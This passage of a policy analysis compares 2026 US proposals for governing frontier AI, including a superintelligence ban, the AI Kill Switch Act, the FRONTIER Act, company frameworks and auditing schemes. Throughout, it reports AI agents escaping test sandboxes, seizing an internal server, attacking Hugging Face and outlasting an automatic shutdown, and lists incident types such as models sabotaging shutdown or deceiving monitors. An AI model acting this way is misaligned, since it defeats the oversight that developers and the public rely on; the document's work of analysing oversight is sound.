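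The bill would also ban any system that has any one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for use inside a company, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The six include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to deceive people, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

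The temporary part would pause all development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. From then on, developers would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to conduct unauthorised cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would seek agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide and would use export controls to hinder its development abroad.

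The pause would therefore have no fixed end date and would last until the department had done its work. This gives whoever runs the department a lot of influence over the result. An administration that disliked the law could end the pause by quickly writing weak rules, and a slow or underfunded department could prolong it for years without deciding that a longer pause was necessary.

*Fortune* considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks might win some Republican support once the new Congress meets in January. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that had already endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, praised the full bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

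### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require some companies to keep the technical ability to stop an AI system running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down completely. It would not restrict what companies may train. It covers systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

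The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

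None of this counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

A company would have 15 days from learning of an incident to report it to the Department of Homeland Security. After determining that a covered incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order.

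Even without a shutdown law, the government has already forced a company to withdraw models. In June, the Commerce Department used export law against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) called this an awkward use of export law and promised that the bill would provide clear authority and a clear process.

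The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce the bill, but he will be in a stronger position because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will control the House from January.

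### Team Human and an international agreement

Neither bill could stop a developer in another country. Team Human, a campaign led by online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, therefore addresses governments everywhere. Its statement calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Mark Rober and the channel Kurzgesagt are among the best-known backers.

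Team Human's *#TeamHuman* proposes that governments track and guard the specialised chips needed to train frontier models, much as they do the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Governments could then restrict how and when anyone builds new AI. The United States, China and other major countries would slow down together under an international watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear rules. The campaign calls this a slowdown, but it amounts to a halt for smarter-than-human AI, which the campaign wants nobody to build until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public agrees to go ahead.

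Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, worked out a stricter version before the incidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed halting dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep today's safe applications. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. He acknowledged that inspectors would find it hard to tell benign AI work from dangerous work.

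### Which systems the laws would cover

The Sanders–Casar bill has the same difficulty. Del Schlangen objected in Reason that it would outlaw models already in use. Among other things, it forbids models that can automate AI research, and the sponsors warned in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The main definition is also loose enough that a prosecutor could argue the best current models meet it, because they already match people across a broad range of tasks. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Casar's skinny bill would need more careful drafting, because the present text mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it.

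Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he has spoken hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expect companies to fix some models and keep them. The sponsors may not see the bill's breadth as a mistake, since they believe current models are already escaping control. But on Schlangen's reading, which the sponsors' words support, Congress would be voting to ban much of today's frontier AI as well as a future superintelligence.

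The dollar thresholds in the Kill Switch Act are much easier to check, but they measure a company's spending and revenue, which are only a rough guide to danger. A new model also has no revenue from the year before its release, so on a literal reading the bill might not cover it until the following year. The bill requires the department to update its definitions within 90 days and every year after that, which would give it a chance to close this gap.

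### Whether a shutdown order would come too late

Under the Kill Switch Act, the government could issue an order only after an incident. OpenAI did not recognise its part in the July attack until a week after it ended, so even an immediate order would have come too late. With 15 days to report, OpenAI could have waited until 4 August to tell the department. Moran has introduced a separate reporting bill that would shorten the deadline to seven days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

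The act might not have applied to the attack. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the agents were no longer in a controlled environment once they had escaped, but the exemption for "other structured testing" is not limited to controlled environments. The published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the attack cannot have shaped it. The act also would not clearly have authorised the June action against Anthropic, because the ability to hack is not in itself a covered incident. Lieu's office presented the bill as a solution to the problems behind both episodes, but the text does not support that claim.

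The list of incidents gives supporters a better answer, because three of the four kinds require no deaths or financial damage. An agent in public use that hid its actions from a monitor would trigger the reporting duty, and the department could step in before anything worse happened. The duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism could matter more than the orders, since OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed during the September escape. To prevent a repeat, Congress would have to clearly extend that duty to models that companies use only internally.

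People who want a ban conclude that the government has to act earlier. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, supports the Kill Switch Act but says the risk of human extinction calls for more work. The Sanders–Casar bill would have a regulator review a developer's plans before development begins, when it is certain not to be too late to stop. But the regulator would know least about the model at that point, so it would probably block some harmless systems.

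### What a shutdown would do to users

Businesses increasingly depend on frontier models, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warned that a government order could suddenly take one away. When writing its rules under the Kill Switch Act, the department would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But users would receive notice only after the order, and an earlier version would be a safe substitute only if it did not have the same fault. A business that could not tolerate an interruption would need a second supplier.

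Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the act, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can monitor and stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. That seems plausible for controls the companies operate themselves, but it is less clear that customers would welcome a government power to shut agents down. The requirement for proportionate action and the right to go to court would offer them some protection.

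A pause on development alone would let users keep the models they already have. The ban on precursor traits could take those models away for much longer than an emergency order would. Its supporters can answer that people would eventually find substitutes for a lost service but could not undo the kind of failure the ban is meant to prevent. How much disruption that justifies depends on how likely such a failure is.

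## The case for independent testing organisations

Even a government with the power to stop a model must first learn that something is wrong with it. In the summer of 2026, governments mostly had to rely on the companies to tell them. The public learned of the main incidents because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce them, and Google confirmed its own only after a newspaper asked. Independent researchers found some other episodes from traces on public websites, but outsiders would have had no such traces to find if an agent had misbehaved only inside a company's network.

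Supporters of independent testing argue that companies should not assess their own work. A company that discloses an incident risks its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, while a rival that keeps quiet faces those risks only if someone finds out. The same pressure can affect how staff respond to a warning. An outside reviewer might also have let OpenAI's hacking tests continue after the alert in June, but it would have had no research schedule to protect.

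Requiring companies to publish more would solve only part of the problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argued that companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential, and that interpreting those details takes expertise. It recommends that, as in other industries, qualified outsiders examine the confidential material and publish a conclusion that everyone else can rely on.

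Outside testers can cause accidents too. Irregular, whose test environments were involved in incidents at all four developers, was an outside firm, though it was working for the developers rather than checking up on them. An independent tester that turned off a model's safeguards would need as secure a sandbox as a contractor does. Anthropic (2026) had anticipated part of this in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, which would require evaluators with access to models without safeguards to have security that matches the damage a failure could do.

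### Testing on the model of aviation

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside that framework, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Models would have to undergo technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. Until then, Anthropic had campaigned mainly for transparency laws. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the important ones. He thought Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, had since shown the risks were real.

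The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. A government agency could run the tests, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei wanted the power to block a model to apply only to these risks, and wanted companies protected from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

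Anthropic's framework would apply to developers that train models using more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would publish a risk report at least every six months, and would release a system card summarising the model's test results with each major release. At least one independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the developer's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would then publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk.

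The framework is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. Under the framework, the evaluator would review the developer's latest risk report, which might predate the newest model. Anthropic suggests fines, a ban on further releases until the developer corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. It offers these as options, so Congress could choose something closer to what Amodei described in his essay.

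### OpenAI's proposal for tests without a veto

OpenAI had published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), eight days earlier. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. Developers would have to submit these models, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

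A separate outside auditor would check each year whether a large developer was following its safety rules. Organisations certified by CAISI would also periodically assess how the most advanced developers use and monitor their models internally. These assessments would have been more relevant to the July attack than a test before release, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in it.

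The plan's most detailed critic is Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In a commentary that shares the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objected that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission is not really a gatekeeper. She compared CAISI's role to that of a well-funded government team that attacks a model and makes the developer disclose the results. She thought this would be enough for most risks but not the worst ones, because neither disclosure nor a later lawsuit can undo a catastrophe.

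Khan also criticised the deadline because CAISI would be most likely to miss it when several companies had new models ready at once, which would weaken the test when it was needed for the most models. She suggested either funding CAISI to match the number of evaluations or giving it a limited extension when it ran late. OpenAI argues that a strong system needs many sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper. Khan saw real value in keeping one government censor from standing between a company and its customers, but pointed out that the plan contains no other way to stop a release.

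### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, wants a competitive market of private verifiers. The law would set the result a developer must achieve, such as an acceptable level of risk. Private bodies, called independent verification organisations, would propose ways to measure it, and the government would decide which bodies to license. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the idea because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. He argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that rules for AI have to stay flexible as capabilities and safety practices change.

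Competition among evaluators improves tests only if someone wants better tests. A developer that chooses its own evaluator may prefer the least demanding one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought the idea of licensed verifiers to Congress in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). They introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with four other members from both parties, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the bill as originally part of a much larger draft, the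 Great American AI Act, which also covered subjects such as AI education and fraud. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends.

The bill has three tiers of duties, and each company must also meet those of the tiers below its own:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations must publish a report on each new model it releases and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
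- A company that has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. It must also send the government regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
- A company that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years must also hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months.

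The auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety framework, while the verifier would judge whether that framework and the company's safety practices are good enough. The bill defines this as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that follows a poor framework could therefore pass the audit and still fail the verifier's assessment. The verifier would send its report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before the government sees it. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days.

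The reporting duty covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

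A company would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe that one had happened. The bill does not define loss of control, so it is unclear which incidents the term covers. On 4 July, OpenAI found that its agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. If that counts as loss of control, a report would have been due by 7 July, the day before OpenAI launched the run that attacked Hugging Face. To prevent the attack, a government official would have had to read the report and act on it within a day, but OpenAI would at least have had to explain to an outsider what had happened.

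The two companies' proposals would have been less likely to produce such a report. Anthropic would count a loss of control only if it caused death or injury, and would allow 15 days to report it. OpenAI would require reports of incidents involving deployed models, but this might exclude the research model that did most of the hacking. Both companies wrote their proposals before the attack.

### How much an audit can establish

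In their January paper, Brundage and colleagues recommended auditing AI companies as a whole, not just their models. The July attack illustrates why, since it depended on a flaw in an internal server and on how staff handled alerts, and testing the model alone would have revealed neither. Auditors would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine systems that a company uses only internally.

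Not every audit deserves the same confidence, so the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less on trust and look at more of the company's systems and processes.
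- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out the possibility that the company had seriously deceived them.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so any law Congress passed now would depend on audits that a dishonest company might be able to cheat. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and have a stake in the demand for audits, which makes their admission about the top levels more credible.

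Audit results can also go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes its models and the software around them. The authors want each finding to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind it no longer hold, with automated monitoring between full reviews. The FRONTIER Act has a version of this, under which a verifier would have seven days to tell the company and the government after deciding that its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

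### Existing reviews, agreements and state laws

The federal government already reviews some models. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, whereas OpenAI wanted CAISI to do it. An intelligence agency knows a lot about hacking, but it is less likely than a civilian science body such as CAISI to publish its methods.

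The framework came out of a White House meeting with the main AI companies in August. The government kept it private, so outsiders cannot tell what the government tests for or what counts as a failure. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about the secrecy.

Although review is voluntary, the government can also restrict models without a company's consent. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, described the result as a licensing scheme in all but name. A law with published tests would give companies more warning of such decisions, and it could both limit the government's power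 and add to it.

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. The two-page document commits companies to four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described:

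1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

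The third layer puts the principle of independent assessment in a document that all six companies signed, but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." US media noted that the accord contains no penalty for breaking a promise, according to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a China National Radio web report.

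That same week, a Republican objection in the Senate blocked a bill by Senator Mark Warner of Virginia that would have made reviews mandatory. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks* that he would keep trying. Senators from both parties had also been negotiating a broader bill. A draft would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

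Three states have already passed binding laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the main terms of the first two, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the third:

- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
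- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which no earlier state law did.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that states passed modest proposals that matched what companies already did, while their most ambitious proposals failed. The Illinois audits go further, and IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the House draft behind the FRONTIER Act built on those audits.

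The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties of their own in this area. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists all three state laws as examples of the clause's targets. OpenAI's plan would also override state laws, and Khan warned of a similar danger there. If Congress cancels those laws before the federal tests and testers exist, nothing will apply in the meantime. Anthropic would keep the state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework.

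The main schemes compare as follows:

| Scheme | Who tests | Who pays | What they examine | Who sees the results | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic framework | Approved private evaluators or a government agency | The developer, the government or a shared industry fund | Four catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them | The public, through the evaluator's review | A government agency, possibly only through a court |
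| OpenAI proposal | CAISI before release, private auditors every year | The government for CAISI, the developer for the auditors | Models due for release, and whether the developer follows its safety rules | CAISI, and the public through the developer's disclosures | Nobody |
| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors | Mainly the company, though the authors want alternatives | The whole company, including internal use of AI | Directors and executives in full, the public in summary | Nobody directly |
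| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | The developer | Safety frameworks and practices, including internal use | The Commerce Department, and the public in redacted form | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| June executive order | The National Security Agency | The government | Models that companies volunteer before release | The government | Nobody under the order itself |
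| White House Accord | Company staff and an outside auditor or evaluator | Presumably the company | The company's own controls | A committee of the company's board | The company |

### One model under two of the schemes

Suppose one of the largest developers trains a model that is far better than its predecessors at breaking into computers. The developer tests it, lets its own staff and agents use it for two months, and then starts selling access.

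Under Anthropic's framework, outsiders could not stop the training or the tests. The developer would measure the model's hacking ability itself. If the model was substantially riskier than those already on sale, the developer would have to cover its internal use in the next risk report, which might be months away. The developer would publish a system card when it released the model. The independent evaluator would look at the model when reviewing the next risk report, or earlier if the developer arranged it.

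If the evaluator then found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards, the agency could fine the developer or forbid it to release its next model. In an extreme case, it could restrict the hacking model. The agency might first have to win in court, depending on which option Congress chose. It could stop the model before release if the developer already had an uncorrected violation, such as a missing report or too little time for the evaluator.

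The FRONTIER Act would involve an outside verifier sooner. The verifier would assess the developer's safety practices continuously and could ask for access to the model while it was still in internal use. If the model escaped from its sandbox during a test, the developer would probably have 72 hours to report it. If the verifier considered the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to explain what it was going to do. A developer that failed to answer would face a fine, but the deadline for making the changes would be set by later regulations.

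The developer could release the model without approval once a report on it had been published. The Secretary of Commerce could stop the release only by issuing an emergency order, which could also cover training and internal use. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The bill allows such an order only for a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that helped criminals rob thousands of small businesses might never meet that threshold, and the attack on Hugging Face fell far short of it. The FRONTIER Act could stop the hacking model earlier than Anthropic's framework could, but only if the model posed a risk that large. The framework would let an agency act on more ordinary failures, such as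 a rushed evaluation, though often only after customers had the model.

### Cost, expertise and who pays the auditors

Khan warned that compulsory audits and evaluations could be a costly barrier for a start-up trying to reach the frontier, while established companies could easily afford them. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this concern by setting its requirements in tiers. A new company would have to publish reports and disclose incidents, but would not need an auditor until it had spent $1 billion on AI development in three years.

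The cost to the government also looks manageable. Khan estimated that the House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI. A company that only just qualified for the bill's top tier would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so CAISI's whole budget would be about 3 per cent of that. In Khan's view, running the tests is relatively cheap, but it is expensive to hire experts whom AI companies also want and to set up computers that can handle classified information.

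Money alone may not produce enough experts. Anthropic concedes that a mature network of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Most people who can test frontier models learned how at the companies that build them, and many could go back. Khan therefore wants conflict-of-interest rules and cooling-off periods between jobs, although these would make recruiting even harder.

She also questions whether the country needs a new private industry for this. Government staff could do the assessments because there are only about five frontier developers, and this might be quicker to set up. Supporters of private verifiers can reply that a developer releases many versions of its models and uses others internally, so the work could soon become too much for a small agency. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers hire specialist subcontractors, and OpenAI suggests using AI to help with assessments.

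Until there are enough experts, some of these rules would have little effect. Under OpenAI's plan, a model could go on sale if CAISI ran out of time to test it. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest developers a year to hire a verifier, but the year would begin only once the government had licensed one with room for a client. In both cases, a shortage of testers would reduce testing rather than delay releases. That protects companies from delays they did not cause, but gives them little reason to help more testers get started.

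The objection about payment is harder to answer. An auditor that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason not to upset it. The FRONTIER Act would bar the developer and the annual auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbid fees that depend on the audit's results. Verifiers would have to show they were independent of the AI industry. They could lose their licence if a developer they had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

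These rules would prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. The bill's rules for the annual audit would not stop it from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This might encourage more organisations to enter the market, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

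Advocates of audits have suggested several remedies. Khan recommends rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of US public companies. Anthropic suggests a common industry fund and random assignment of auditors. Together, the fund and random assignment would do the most to make auditors independent, because an auditor would not depend on any one developer for its fees or its next job.

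Government testers would not depend on fees from developers, but they would answer to politicians, who have their own interests. The administration that would supervise them forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June and told companies in September to police themselves.

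## The case against slowing down or making tests compulsory

Two days after Amodei published his September essay, TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reported that President Trump had ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Later that month he told reporters the country would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) quotes a post in which Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

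Trump and many others oppose the proposals, but for different reasons. Some think AI is too valuable to delay, others think it isn't capable enough to justify the alarm, and several distrust the AI companies more than they distrust AI.

### The administration and David Sacks

The Trump administration was wary even of voluntary tests. In May, Trump shelved an order that would have let companies submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had favoured the plan, while David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against it. The order Trump signed in June kept the review voluntary and shortened it to 30 days at most. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that the United States also secured a G20 agreement on light-touch regulation.

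Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In June he warned against an "FDA for AI", a body whose approval AI models would need, as medicines need the Food and Drug Administration's. He feared that it would make the United States lose its lead over China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

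Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, answered Amodei's essay within a day. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the frontier (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But he objected to the antitrust waiver they wanted in return, which he argued would let them "form a cartel". He also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. He thinks liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

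When six companies signed the White House's voluntary accord on 29 September, Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Amodei signed too, but told reporters the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. There is a reasonable case for Sacks's view, since developers know their models better than any official does and can fix a fault without waiting for Congress. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues more generally for restraint in lawmaking, because forecasts of technology are unreliable and early laws can lead to biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. It favours having judges adapt existing law case by case.

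But liability deters a company only if the victim can find out who caused the harm, and Hugging Face could not identify its intruder until OpenAI came forward. Product liability is also hard to apply when the harm comes from a research model that nobody sold, so a victim might have to prove negligence instead. And no company could pay in full for a catastrophe that cost more than its assets.

Constantin points out that from 9 December the European Union will apply strict product liability to standalone software, so victims will not have to prove negligence. But the EU's AI Act also puts safety duties on developers of the most capable models, so Europe uses both liability and regulation. The federal law that Amodei outlined on 30 November would also leave companies open to lawsuits even if they complied with it, which answers one of Sacks's objections.

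### The cost of delay

Trump expects AI to surpass the Industrial Revolution and has vowed not to "stifle" it. If he is even partly right about its value, a delay would mean that some people die of diseases AI would have helped to cure sooner, and that others stay poorer for longer. Nobody can identify these people, so politicians may give them less weight than the victims of an accident.

In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier argue against a bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt the construction of data centres. They regard a pause on data centres as a pause on AI, because AI development depends on computing power, and they do not think it would buy time for safety.

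In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) opposed that year's pause letter, arguing that a delay would achieve very little and could drive talent away from innovative companies. He also asked what proof would be enough to let work resume, and feared that politicians would keep extending the pause. A reader of the newsletter Slow Boring worried that a slowdown would burst the AI bubble and bring down the economy.

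About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of just over 8 billion. As a rough illustration, if a one-year delay postponed advances that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, 6 million more people would die, or about 0.075 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only lives, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. Anyone who takes extinction seriously will consider that a small reduction, but someone who thinks the risk is practically zero will conclude that the delay would cause 6 million deaths without any benefit.

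Delaying AI could cost more than a lesser disaster would. A hijacked internet, as in Amodei's scenario, might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If AI added just 1 per cent to world output, that would be worth more than $1 trillion a year, so postponing the gain by a year would cost more than the disaster. Only the risk of something much worse could therefore justify a long delay. A short delay is easier to justify, especially as people could keep using existing models.

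Some supporters of AI progress favor pacing. Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that careful development reaches the benefits sooner because it avoids serious failures. He sums this up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". OpenAI's experience gives his argument some support. The company halted training twice in three months, and Condon reported that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. A planned wait might have caused less delay than these unplanned stops. But Rao's argument works only if a slower pace prevents failures, and that depends on what caused them.

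### Bad engineering or dangerous models

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and warned that AI companies were racing to build systems they would not be able to control. His posts drew more than 173 million views. In *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, Ed Zitron (2026), a writer who considers the AI industry a financial bubble, complained that Coxon described AI as an unstoppable force when it was "poorly-programmed cloud software" running on the computers of some of the world's largest companies. Zitron thinks talk of AI having "plans" lets the people who run those companies escape responsibility. He also argues that AI has already done harm that Coxon ignores, such as ChatGPT's part in suicides and pollution from gas turbines that power data centres.

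Much of what happened over the summer supports the idea that companies were at fault. Irregular's test environments had open connections, and OpenAI let its tests continue after an alert in June. According to a *New York Times* report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives had also dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before the hacking started. A company doesn't have to delay its next model to check a connection, act on a warning or install a working shutdown switch.

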